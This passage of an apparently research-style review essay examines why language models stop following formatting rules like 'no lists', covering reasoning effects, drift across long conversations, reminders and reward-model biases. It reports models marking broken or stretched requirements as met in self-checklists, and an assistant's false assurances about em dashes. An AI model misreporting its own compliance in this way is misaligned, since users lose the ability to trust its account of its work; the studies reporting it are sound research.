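Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, found worse results in mathematics. They attached one, two or three rules to each of 420 problems and tested 23 reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed all the rules in a prompt 50.71% of the time. Models tended to follow the rules less often after training to reason better, and also when their reasoning was longer. Forcing a model to keep its reasoning short improved its rule-following but made its mathematics worse. Fu and colleagues suggest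 that long reasoning moves the answer too far from the instruction. If so, something like drift can happen during the reasoning, before the user has read any of the reply.

Li and colleagues looked for this inside a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They measured how much attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes, went to the words stating the rules. The model usually gave those words less attention in its answer when it reasoned first. The drop was larger when reasoning had led the model to break a rule. This fits the distance account, but it does not prove that the lower attention caused the failures.

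Neither study is mainly about unwanted lists. The formatting rules in Fu and colleagues' test included "exactly 3 bullet points", which hardly goes against a model's habits. *Inverse IFEval* is more relevant, and reasoning models often did better on formatting in it. Qwen3-235B scored 57.9% in English in its Thinking version and 21.7% in its Instruct version. The smaller Qwen3-30B scored 31.3% and 16.0%. But the Thinking and Instruct versions are separate models with different training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored practically the same as V3 in English and worse in Chinese.

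Reasoning also seems to help models avoid forbidden words. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played a version of the game Taboo, in which they had to describe a word without using certain related words. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b kept to the rule 97.4% of the time when it reasoned first, and less often when it didn't.

Reasoning seems to help when the model uses it to check the rule and hurt when the model uses it for something else. In a second experiment that supports this, Li and colleagues had models review their own answers and revise them if necessary. Qwen2.5-7B, which had fallen from 63.6% to 57.7% when it reasoned, rose to 74.3% with the review. The weakest models got worse, perhaps because they judged their own answers poorly.

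A model does not need to reason before answering to follow a simple ban on markdown. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o do not, and both reached zero markdown in Freeburg's essays. The effect of reasoning is also becoming harder to test because, according to Anthropic's current guide, developers cannot switch it off in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

### "Write in paragraphs" or "no lists"

Since 2025, Anthropic has advised developers to ask Claude for prose instead of forbidding markdown, but it has not published measurements to support this advice. The sample prompt for reducing markdown in its current guide describes the desired prose but also contains "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points", so whoever wrote it evidently did not think prohibitions were useless.

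The best test of positive against negative wording used answer length. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models 100 short questions and asked for an exact number of words, changing only how the request was phrased. Across eleven models, "Answer using exactly N words" worked 49.5% of the time, "Do not use more or fewer than N words" 39.0%, and "Avoid using any number of words other than N" 28.9%. Yet when five annotators judged what each version required, at least 90% of their judgements for every wording were that it meant exactly N words.

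Other results from the same study suggest that a good part of the apparent problem with negative wording may come from long sentences that put the important part last. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" is negative and clumsy, but it worked 50.1% of the time, as often as the plain request. The team also tried two more positive versions on nine of the models. The short original worked 54.9% of the time, a longer sentence 48.2%, and a sentence that left the number until the end 36.7%. The "avoid" version was only slightly worse, at 33.8%.

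The order reversed for a structural rule. Zhan and colleagues asked six models for an answer in strict JSON with nothing around it. The positive wording worked 13.1% of the time, the negative 16.1% and the "avoid" version 20.6%. Nearly all the failures were answers that a program could not read as JSON. A likely cause is the markdown code block that assistants often put around JSON, which the checking program did not remove. If so, this is the study's closest test of unwanted markdown, and the prohibitions worked better than the positive wording. However, all three versions did badly, and a 7.5-point difference across six models is weak evidence for a general rule.

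A common argument for positive wording is that mentioning something makes the model more likely to produce it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) investigates how bans can backfire in this way, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to answer in one word while avoiding a particular word. This makes the problem about as severe as it can be, because the forbidden word is often the obvious answer. Naming what is forbidden does much less harm when the model has more possible wordings. In *Don't Say It!*, Google's small Gemma 3 4B avoided the listed words in 34.0% of its descriptions without a ban, and in 91.2% when the prompt banned them.

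*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* reports that "use X" seemed easier for models to follow than "do not use Y". It suggests that a ban requires the model to suppress its usual solution, whereas a positive instruction gives it another one. This could well apply to formatting too. A model told not to use bullets still has to choose another way to present 23 foods, and "write in paragraphs" specifies one.

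Asking for paragraphs and banning lists are not equivalent instructions, though, so they are harder to compare than two ways of asking for eight words. Both allow headers and bold phrases, but "no lists" also allows the stack of clipped one-line statements that ChatGPT users have complained about. Freeburg's instruction asked for prose and named what to leave out. So did the one in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), a study of how much helpfulness answers lose under bans like this. Their results therefore cannot show which half of the instruction produced the effect. Testing that would require giving the same models the same list-like questions with each half alone, worded in equally short sentences, and counting headers and bold text as well as bullets.

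## Tests over long conversations

Suppose each of a model's replies has a 2% chance of breaking a formatting instruction, independently of the others. The model would do well in a test like Freeburg's, where it would follow the instruction in ten essays in a row 82% of the time. In a conversation with 50 replies, the chance that it follows the instruction every time is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so about 64% of such conversations would contain at least one slip.

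Some of the gap between near-perfect single replies and the forum complaints about long chats may therefore come from occasional failures adding up over many replies. With a constant 2% chance of failure per reply, a rule can hold for thirty messages and then fail, and the user would naturally think the model had forgotten it.

The 64% figure assumes that slips are independent, which is a simplification. If they come mostly from a few awkward questions, or if one slip leads to another, they will cluster in fewer conversations, and less than 64% will contain one. Counting conversations with a slip also doesn't show whether the rate rises as a conversation goes on. A rate that climbed steadily from zero to 4% over 50 turns would affect the same 64% of conversations as a constant 2%, but three-quarters of the slips would come in the second half. To detect drift, researchers have to measure the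 failure rate at each turn.

### Fifty turns under one rule

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured this using rules that people had given to chatbots in real conversations from 2023. A language model extracted the rules, and the team kept the 1,446 that suit many kinds of question, that automated judges can agree on, and that models do not already follow by default. Examples include "Present facts in bullet point form", "Don't use any pronouns" and "Include grammar mistakes".

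The team then simulated 200 users, each asking 50 questions over an imagined day. No question depended on an earlier answer. The opening message gave the rule and made clear that it applied throughout, for example with "In every reply, abide by this rule".

SEQUOR tests eleven models under five regimes: one rule for the whole conversation, three rules from the start, one rule that the user regularly replaces, rules that accumulate up to three, and a random mixture of additions and replacements. The regular replacement and accumulation regimes each have two versions, with changes every 5 or every 10 turns. There are 1,400 conversations in all, and GPT-oss-120B judged whether each reply followed every rule in force.

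With a single rule, average accuracy was 26 percentage points lower at turn 50 than at turn 1. The abstract gives a fall of just over 11%, which seems to describe the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. These are the falls for eight of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | One rule | Three rules from the start | Rule replaced every 10 turns | Rule added every 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
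| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 44.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.0 | 54.5 | 19.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 |
| Average of all eleven | 26.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 65.4 |

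If the failure rate were constant, the falls would be near zero. For most of these models the rate rises, so accumulation explains only part of the decline. The last column exaggerates the rise, because a reply has to satisfy one rule at the start and three at the end. Size is a poor guide to which models drift. Qwen3-4B lost far less than GPT-oss-120B, which is about thirty times as large. None of the eleven is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the falls may well be smaller for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

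The results don't support the Gemini forum user's claim of a common limit of about 30,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell by 30 points in single-rule conversations that averaged only 28,000 tokens in total. GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy hardly fell, though its single-rule conversations were nearly as long, averaging 25,000 tokens.

Another possible explanation is that the rule was no longer in some models' input. When a conversation exceeded the amount of text a model could process at once, the team used a sliding window, which could have removed the opening message. GPT-oss-120B's responses were so long that its conversations averaged 95,000 tokens, so this may have affected some of them. It probably doesn't explain the result for Gemma 3 27B, which lost 40 points in conversations a third as long. In the random mixture, every active rule was at most about 15 turns old, and average accuracy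 still fell by 27 points.

### The judge and the choice of rules

The judge also makes mistakes. Canaverde and colleagues tested it on answers written to follow or break a rule. It wrongly failed 11.5% of the answers that followed the rule and passed only 0.7% of those that broke it, so a model that always followed its rule would score about 88%.

The judge's errors affect the level of the scores more than the trend. The judge saw a single reply and a rule, without the conversation, so there is no obvious reason it would be harsher at turn 50. If its error rates stayed the same, the measured fall of 26 points would understate a true fall of about 30. The judge could still have exaggerated the trend if later replies were more often borderline.

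These figures combine all kinds of rule, which is a bigger problem for the question of unwanted lists. SEQUOR sorts its rules into language, style, format and number but reports no separate accuracy for format. Its examples include several requests for bullets and few bans on formatting, so it may be better evidence about models dropping formatting they were asked to use than about models returning to formatting they were told to avoid.

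The choice of rules also makes it hard to separate drift from the learned default. The team removed rules that models follow anyway, so every remaining rule requires something models don't usually do. A model that loses track of such a rule will probably return to its default and break the rule.

Whenever the simulated user replaced the rule with a new one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. These models can therefore still follow new instructions late in a long conversation. How long ago an instruction was given seems to matter more than the length of the conversation.

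But accuracy fell faster under the new rules than it had under the first one. When the rule changed every ten turns, the last change came at turn 41, and by turn 50 average accuracy was 23 points below its starting level. With a single rule, accuracy took the whole conversation to fall about as far. By turn 41 the history contained forty replies written under other rules, and the models may have been copying them.

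### Breaking a rule the model can repeat

An instruction might lose influence because the model can no longer find it or gives it too little weight. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tried to distinguish these two causes with the DriftBench benchmark. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm requirements, such as a limit on resources. In some six-turn conversations the user wrote only "Continue," while in others the user pressed for changes with messages such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component."

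After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the requirements, so that the question could not act as a reminder. In all 1,423 conversations where the last restatement was not cut off, the model restated the requirements with at least 80% accuracy. Many of its proposals still broke or stretched the requirements.

The measured rate of this failure depends heavily on the judge. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, the share of conversations under pressure that combined a correct restatement with a proposal that did not fully comply ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Opus rated 91% of these failures as stretching a requirement rather than clearly violating it. In a smaller sample, human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of proposals written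 under pressure and 7.7% of those written in a single reply.

The model could restate the requirements, which is evidence against simple forgetting. It may still have drifted in a weaker sense, by giving the requirements less weight while writing the proposal. The brief was still in the conversation, and a direct question about the requirements makes them the subject of the answer in a way that a request for more novelty does not.

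The models were also poor at detecting their own failures. Kruthof asked the models to include a checklist of requirements with the final proposal. The five commercial models' checklists included 229 requirements that the judge considered stretched or broken. The models marked 223 of these as met and flagged none. An assistant's claim that it is following a rule is poor evidence that it is, as was also the case with ChatGPT's assurances about em dashes.

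The content of the later messages reduced compliance more than their number did. Messages that applied pressure lowered the average score for following requirements by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with messages that said "Continue." Kruthof also scored one of the weaker models, Gemini Flash-Lite, turn by turn. Its share of non-compliant proposals jumped from 42% to 79% when the pressure began at turn 2, then rose only to 87% by turn 5. If distance from the brief were the main cause, the increase should have been more gradual.

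Something similar could happen with formatting. The Lisbon user's question about what to bring to a viewing may work like "Add one more component", making it harder to follow an earlier rule that still applies. Research requirements are rather different from layout, though. Kruthof's models also broke prohibitions least often, failing 2.5% of them compared with 19.8% of resource limits, which is mildly encouraging for an instruction like "no lists".

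Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, does blame forgetting, but used a different benchmark with almost the same name, DRIFT-BENCH. Models solved scheduling, seating and logic puzzles while the user added one to three conditions per turn. GPT-oss-120B's accuracy fell from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth. But the puzzles get harder as conditions are added, even for somebody who remembers them all. In the version with the best results, the software also gave the model a running record of the conditions. Nearly all the remaining errors were answers that conflicted with this record, even though the record itself was consistent. This looks more like Kruthof's finding than like forgetting.

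### Reminders

If an instruction loses its effect as a conversation grows longer, repeating it should help. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drift No More?* with three small or older models that played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal. In some conversations, the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. Another model then scored from 1 to 5 how well the customer's messages fitted the goal. Reminders raised the average score from 2.84 to 3.30 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 2.86 to 3.38 for Qwen2 7B and from 2.69 to 3.42 for Llama 3.1 70B. The size of these gains is less certain than their direction, because another table in the paper gives much higher scores for what looks like the same comparison, with gains of 0.2 to 0.6.

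The team also measured how far each model's next-word predictions were from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for a model that keeps to its goal. The measure, KL divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. Reminders reduced it by 6% to 12%.

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. They write D(t) for the divergence at turn t and fit a straight line to its changes:

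D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

On average, the divergence stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the divergence settles at 20.4. The team interprets the negative b as a force that reduces the divergence when it gets too high.

That reading is too strong, because b would also be about −1 if the divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, with an unusually high turn usually followed by a lower one. The values without reminders ranged from −0.96 to −1.43. The fit is therefore evidence that divergence did not keep growing over eight turns, but not that anything was pulling it back. Eight turns is also a short test compared with SEQUOR's fifty.

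These fitted levels come from a second task that involves formatting. The models had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in an academic tone and within a word limit, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. With reminders at turns 3 and 6, Llama 3.1 8B's fitted level fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but Llama 3.1 70B's rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. In the paper's worked example, the smaller model keeps its three bullets throughout and breaks only the word limit. The printed answers are far shorter than the word counts beside them, so the example is probably an illustration rather than a transcript.

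Reminders helped less in DriftBench, where later requests worked against the original ones. Kruthof had some models review the brief after turns 2 and 4. Qwen3-235B's rate of breaking requirements it could restate fell from 55% to 36%, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell only from 93% to 92%, and Gemini Pro's did not change. A reminder can make an instruction prominent again, but it doesn't remove the conflict with the user's latest request.

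### Repeating the instruction or training the model

*DIAL* (2026) found a much larger effect of repetition. It tested Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, in ten-turn conversations where the user told it to express a particular concept in every answer. Judges gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, answering the question and reading fluently. By the tenth turn, the score had fallen to 0.25 when the user gave the instruction only once, but was 1.34 when every message repeated it.

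Most of the decline came between the first and second answers, when the score for expressing the concept dropped from 1.44 to 0.64. Because this happened after only one exchange, Gemma may have interpreted the instruction as covering only the first question. A model could interpret "no lists, please" the same way. SEQUOR's users said that their rule covered the whole conversation, which may partly explain why its models' performance declined more slowly.

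DIAL is a small network added to the model. It reads the instruction separately and adjusts the model's internal state at every token, so the instruction does not have to remain prominent in the conversation. Its overall score still fell to 0.75 at turn ten. The researchers had trained it only on single requests, so they trained a new version with one to four unrelated turns before half of the requests. This version scored between 1.33 and 1.49 at all ten turns.

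Another result in the same experiment suggests that training on longer conversations does not by itself cure drift. The researchers gave the same training to a version of the model that reads its instruction from a line of text at the start of its first answer. That version still lost the concept at the second turn and scored 0.12 at the tenth. The longer conversations helped only when the added network kept applying the instruction at every token. The experiment also did not involve layout. Reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations with automatically checked rules is a more direct way to train the assistant itself.

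### OpenAI's advice on where to put instructions

In the passage that *FYI* quotes, OpenAI's advice to keep reminding GPT-5 of a markdown instruction comes straight after a sample instruction to use markdown. The instruction that lost its effect was therefore a request for formatting, so the advice doesn't confirm that assistants drift back to bullets and headers.

Long conversations don't seem to pull every model toward formatting. If they did, a request for markdown should have been one of the last instructions to fade, but GPT-5 seems to have drifted toward its plain-text default, as Dartmouth warned its users it could. A hidden message like the one a forum member described might have had the same effect.

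OpenAI wrote that assistants "occasionally" stop following formatting instructions in long conversations, and that a reminder every three to five user messages gave "consistent adherence". A conversation of 50 user messages would need between 10 and 16 reminders. In *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, a developer called repeating the instruction "kind of awkward" but was willing to do it if it worked.

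If distance causes drift, placing an instruction nearer to the reply should also help. OpenAI's Responses API has done this with top-level instructions since GPT-6.2, though apparently not to reduce drift. OpenAI discusses the change in connection with caching, which saves money by reusing the processing of text that stays the same at the start of successive requests. It recommends top-level instructions for guidance that applies only to the current request, and a message at the very beginning for reusable instructions, where they can be cached. A standing ban on lists is reusable, so a developer who follows this advice will put it where it is most likely to lose its effect if distance does cause drift. OpenAI's guide includes no comparison of how well GPT-6.2 obeys a rule in the two places.

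Developers can keep the formatting rule at the beginning of the conversation and add a short reminder to a new user message from time to time. This leaves the earlier text unchanged, so it can still be cached.

### Copying from earlier turns

To separate copying from drift, researchers could take a conversation with a "no lists" rule and write one of the earlier replies in two versions, one in prose and one in bullets, keeping its content and the rest of the conversation the same. If the next reply contained bullets more often after the bulleted version, copying would be the cause.

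The experiments above did not do this, and checking their transcripts for slips that follow other slips would not be enough. Some rules are harder to follow than others, so failures would cluster in the conversations with hard rules even if no reply influenced the next.

The multi-turn results in *DIAL* are some evidence against strong copying of earlier answers. Every answer stayed in the conversation, and Gemma's first answer clearly expressed the concept, but its second mostly failed to continue the pattern. Copying may be stronger for layout, since a column of bullets is a more regular pattern than a recurring idea.

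In SEQUOR's replacement regime, accuracy returned to its first-turn level when a new rule was given at turn 41, which suggests that a recent instruction can override a long history. If models mainly imitated their earlier replies, they should have often broken the new rule from the start. Imitation could still have contributed to the fast decline afterwards, once the new rule was no longer in the latest message.

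Models can also follow a withdrawn request when they have no earlier reply to copy. In *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, Zhu (2026) gave models a series of messages in which the user asked for extra functions in a program and then withdrew one of the requests. The models wrote the program only once, at the end. Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of cases when the user had asked for two extras, and in 40.3% when the user had asked for eight. Two stronger models never did.

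If bullets continue after a user withdraws a request for them, that does not prove copying, because the old request is still in the conversation and may be enough to cause them. Zhu reduced the relapses by replacing the history of requests and withdrawals with a single list of the current rules. A developer whose users keep changing their minds about formatting could do the same.

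## Whether reward models penalise formatting the user ruled out

Counting how often an assistant breaks a formatting rule doesn't show whether its training encouraged it to. According to the reward hypothesis, reward models give answers extra credit for bullets and bold and deduct too little when the user has ruled them out, so reinforcement learning makes formatted answers more likely even in those cases. Whether this is true depends on how large the credit and the deduction are, and researchers have studied the credit far more than the deduction.

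### The odds of a formatted answer

Suppose a user asks what to bring to a flat viewing and adds "no lists". For simplicity, assume the assistant can give only two answers with the same content, one in bullets and one in prose. Before reinforcement learning, it would use bullets nine times in ten despite the request, so the starting odds of bullets to prose are 9:1.

Let a be the bonus that the reward model adds to the bulleted answer's score for its formatting, and b the penalty that it subtracts because the answer disobeys the user. The bulleted answer then scores a − b more than the prose one. (These letters have nothing to do with the a and b in the equation for drift.)

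Developers rarely train for the score alone. They also charge the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, because otherwise, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The charge is a number β multiplied by the KL divergence, the measure of distance between two sets of probabilities that Dongre and colleagues used for drift. Training therefore aims for the highest value of

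average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

A short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the best solution. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), where exp(z) means 2.718 to the power of z, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Dividing the probability of bullets by the probability of prose removes the rescaling, along with any part of the score that the two answers share:

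odds after training = starting odds × exp((a − b)/β)

With starting odds of 9:1, a = 1 and β = 0.5, the penalty makes this much difference:

| Penalty b | Odds of bullets after training | Share of answers in bullets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.02 to 1 | 2% |

If the penalty only equals the bonus, the assistant ignores the instruction as often as it did before. Bringing bullets down to half of the answers takes a penalty of b = 2.1, over twice the bonus, because the penalty must also overcome the model's initial habit of using them. Even at b = 4, 2% of answers still have bullets, so most conversations of 50 replies would contain at least one slip if slips are independent.

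Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set out in *RewardBench 2*, a gap of 1 between two scores predicts that judges would choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. So a = 1 is a moderate preference for bullets. With b = 4, the gap is 3 in favour of prose, so the reward model predicts that about 95% of judges would choose the prose answer once the user has said "no lists". That prediction doesn't seem unreasonable.

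Developers often use a smaller β than the example does. Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their main reinforcement learning runs, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 for direct preference optimisation. Reward models use different scales, so these values are not directly comparable with 0.5, but a smaller β makes the result more extreme. If β were 0.05 in the example, bullets would fall from 99.8% of answers at b = 0.8 to 2% at b = 1.3, because the result would depend almost entirely on whether the penalty is larger than the bonus.

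Starting odds of 9:1 are also pessimistic, because instruction tuning has usually taught the model to follow requests before reinforcement learning begins. With β = 0.5 again, a model that starts at 1:9, obeying nine times in ten, would end up using bullets 45% of the time with no penalty and 1.5% of the time with b = 2.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the best possible solution, which real training only approximates. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, the network may be unable to represent that solution, and training then tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs. After such a collapse, an assistant might use bullets almost always or almost never, regardless of the odds the formula predicted.

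Real assistants also choose among far more than two answers. The exponential gives most weight to the highest-scoring ones, so a few very high-scoring bulleted answers could matter more than the average bonus suggests.

More seriously, the formula treats each request separately, whereas one network has to handle them all. If very few training requests contain "no lists", the penalty rarely applies, and the model may carry over the habit it learns from ordinary requests to those that rule out lists. The assistant could then keep using bullets even though the reward model would penalise them heavily. A better reward model would not fix this, because the fault would lie in the choice of training requests.

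The formula also has no term for the length of the conversation. If a, b and the starting odds are fixed, the assistant is as likely to use formatting the user ruled out in its first reply as in its fiftieth, which does not match the decline that Canaverde and colleagues measured. The reward hypothesis can explain drift only if the penalty shrinks, or the starting odds worsen, as the instruction gets further back in the conversation.

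### The bonus for formatting

The evidence that preference models favour formatting is strong for bold and mixed for lists. Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested clearly favoured bold, but some had little or no preference for lists.

Those tests show how often a reward model scores formatted text higher, but not by how much. A reward model that added a hundredth of a point for every bold phrase would score the bold version higher every time, yet a tiny penalty for disobeying the user would cancel that advantage.

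Training experiments are better evidence that the bonus can be large enough to matter. Zhang and colleagues also tried two online methods, in which the assistant keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. Both increased bold and lists more than the offline training described earlier. After one round with 20,000 prompts, online preference optimisation had produced about as much formatting bias as offline training with 60,000. The experiment shows how fast an assistant can pick up a bonus, but the team had planted a preference for bold and lists in this reward model, so it doesn't show how large the bonus usually is.

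In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that raters and open reward models also favoured the phrase "rather than", which was seven times as common in 2026 papers on language processing as in 2019 ones. Two experienced researchers, however, were each annoyed by about one in ten of the 2026 uses. The team conjectures that judges who compare single responses can reward the phrase without experiencing how tiresome it becomes with repetition. If that is right, people might likewise prefer a bulleted answer in a one-off comparison but be tired of bullets by the tenth reply.

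Developers can reduce the bonus. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one meant for quality and one for formatting, and penalised the quality output for correlating with the number of list items. Its preference for lists dropped from 92.5% to 54%, with no loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. But removing the bonus would not by itself make an assistant obey, since the odds in the example stay at 9:1 when a = 0 and b = 0.

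Training a reward model to ignore style could backfire, since the model has to detect bullets in order to penalise them. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tries to tie rewards more closely to the intent of the prompt, and tests part of its method on answers that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in a different style without changing the facts. Treating style as a distraction makes sense for most questions, but not when a user has said "no lists", because style is then part of the request.

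### The penalty for disobedience

Some evidence comes from the precise instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025. They took real requests from chatbot users and added a rule to each, such as "Answer without the letter u" or a request for an emoji at the end of every sentence. Each of the 160 prompts comes with four answers, and a program checked that one follows the rule and three break it. A reward model passes a prompt if it gives the highest score to the answer that follows the rule, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

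Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open reward model, did best among the leading models at 66.3%. General models used as judges scored 61.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 54.4% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 41.9% (Claude Opus 4). With only 160 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of seven or eight points, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. Malik and colleagues write in the paper's introduction that the leading models score below 40%, which does not match their table. They may have written that passage before they added the newest models.

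A score of 66.3% is less bad than it looks, because the answer that follows the instruction has to beat all three of the others. If the same model compared it with just one answer that didn't, the model would be wrong at most about a third of the time, and probably less. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on the same data, and the larger model did not do better. A version with 8 billion parameters scored 44.4%, and one with 70 billion scored 41.9%.

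This test is also easier for reward models than a "no lists" test would be. All four answers to a prompt come from the same assistant, and the team checked that following the rule had not made the compliant answer worse. The answers therefore differ fairly little in quality and formatting, and the penalty for breaking the rule only has to outweigh those differences. When a user bans lists, the penalty has to outweigh the bonus that reward models give for lists.

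Newer results are worse for dedicated reward models and better for general ones. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions, averaging more than five rules each. People or checking programs judged which rules each answer followed, and the benchmark includes only pairs in which one answer did at least as well on every rule and better on at least one. The scores below are Kendall correlations, which are 1 if a judge orders every pair correctly and around 0 if it does no better than chance.

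| Judge | Average | Single request | Conversation | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.189 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model from RewardBench 2 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.054 |

If a judge never gives ties, a correlation of 0.133 means it orders about 57% of pairs correctly, and 0.039 means about 52%. The best open reward model here was therefore close to chance when the rules involved a system prompt, which is where developers usually put an instruction such as "plain text only". It probably scored much lower than on RewardBench 2 because two answers could differ on just one rule out of five or six.

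Gemini 3 Flash was worse at judging answers in conversations than answers to single requests, and Wen and colleagues found that judges in general got worse from about four turns on. These results are relevant to drift because they are what one would expect if the penalty weakened as the instruction got further back in the conversation. But the two dedicated reward models in the table did slightly better on conversations.

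### Scores that hardly depend on the request

A reward model can penalise disobedience only if its preference between two answers depends on the request. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that ordinary training does little to ensure this. Nearly every pair of answers in the training data appears with only one prompt, so a model can learn from the answers alone to separate the chosen ones from the rejected ones.

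Researchers tested an open reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by replacing the prompts in two of its training datasets with random ones. On average, the model still scored the same answer in a pair higher, by a similar margin.

Mao and colleagues then split the gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not. The prompt-free part is the constant that, once subtracted, leaves the model with no preference on average over the prompts that could have led to those answers. Suppose a bulleted answer beats a prose one by 3 points under an ordinary question and by 1 point when the user adds "no lists", and both prompts are equally likely. The prompt-free part is 2, and the prompt-related part is +1 for the ordinary question and −1 for the ban. The ban reduces the bulleted answer's lead by the penalty b, which is 2, but the bonus a is 3, so the bulleted answer still wins.

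*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question changed the scores of reasoning solutions relatively little. This is weak evidence that reward models ignore formatting instructions, because a worked solution usually makes clear what the question was, whereas a bulleted answer contains no trace of a request for prose.

On the other side, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, rescored answers under the wrong prompts and found that the scores fell, so reward models' scores do depend on the prompt. But a model can mark down a bulleted answer and a plain one equally for being off-topic and still prefer the bulleted one by the same margin, because an equal deduction cancels out in the odds formula.

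In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to select the top 30% from a pool of answers to the IFEval prompts. When they subtracted each prompt's typical score before selecting, the share of selected answers that obeyed the prompt's instructions fell by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. This suggests that part of the apparent link between reward and obedience came from differences between prompts, not from ranking the answers to one prompt correctly.

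Reward models can detect when only one of two answers misses the point. The Skywork model that scored 66.3% on precise instructions scored 98.4% on another part of RewardBench 2, where the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question. It seems much more sensitive to the subject of a request than to the rules attached to it.

The experiment closest to a test of formatting bans was about length. For a random half of the examples in a public preference dataset, Mao and colleagues added a copy with the preference reversed and a length instruction in the prompt to justify the reversal. If people had chosen the longer answer, the researchers added an instruction to make the response "as short as possible" and labelled the shorter answer as better. If people had chosen the shorter answer, the researchers asked for a long one. A reward model could learn both preferences without conflict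 if it used the added instruction.

Ordinary training failed to separate the part of the reward that depends on the prompt from the part that doesn't. The prompt-free part came to dominate, and it strongly favoured the answers that people had originally rejected. The model's average accuracy on a general benchmark was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model that never saw the reversed copies. Concentrating training on examples with a small prompt-free gap brought accuracy back up to 51.6%. The model was small, with 1 billion parameters, and the benchmark did not test whether it had learned to respect requests about length. Still, the experiment shows that adding examples of an instruction to the training data doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn when the instruction applies.

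### An experiment on "no lists"

None of these studies reports how reward models score a bulleted answer against a prose one when the user has asked for no lists. Researchers could easily test this using pairs of answers with the same content, one in bullets and one in prose. They would score each pair twice, once with the plain question and once with "no lists" added to it. The penalty for ignoring the instruction would be the bulleted answer's score advantage under the plain question minus its advantage when lists are ruled out.

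Zhang and colleagues have already run the comparison without a formatting ban, and several of the reward models are free to download. If most of the models still scored the bulleted answer higher under the ban, that would directly support the reward hypothesis. If the ban reversed the preference by a wide margin, defenders of the hypothesis would have to argue that developers hardly ever train on requests that rule out formatting.

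It would also be worth repeating the test with the ban in a system prompt, and with several exchanges between the ban and the answer. If the penalty was large at first and shrank as the conversation went on, that would connect the reward hypothesis to drift, but nobody has measured this yet.

### The leading laboratories' reward models

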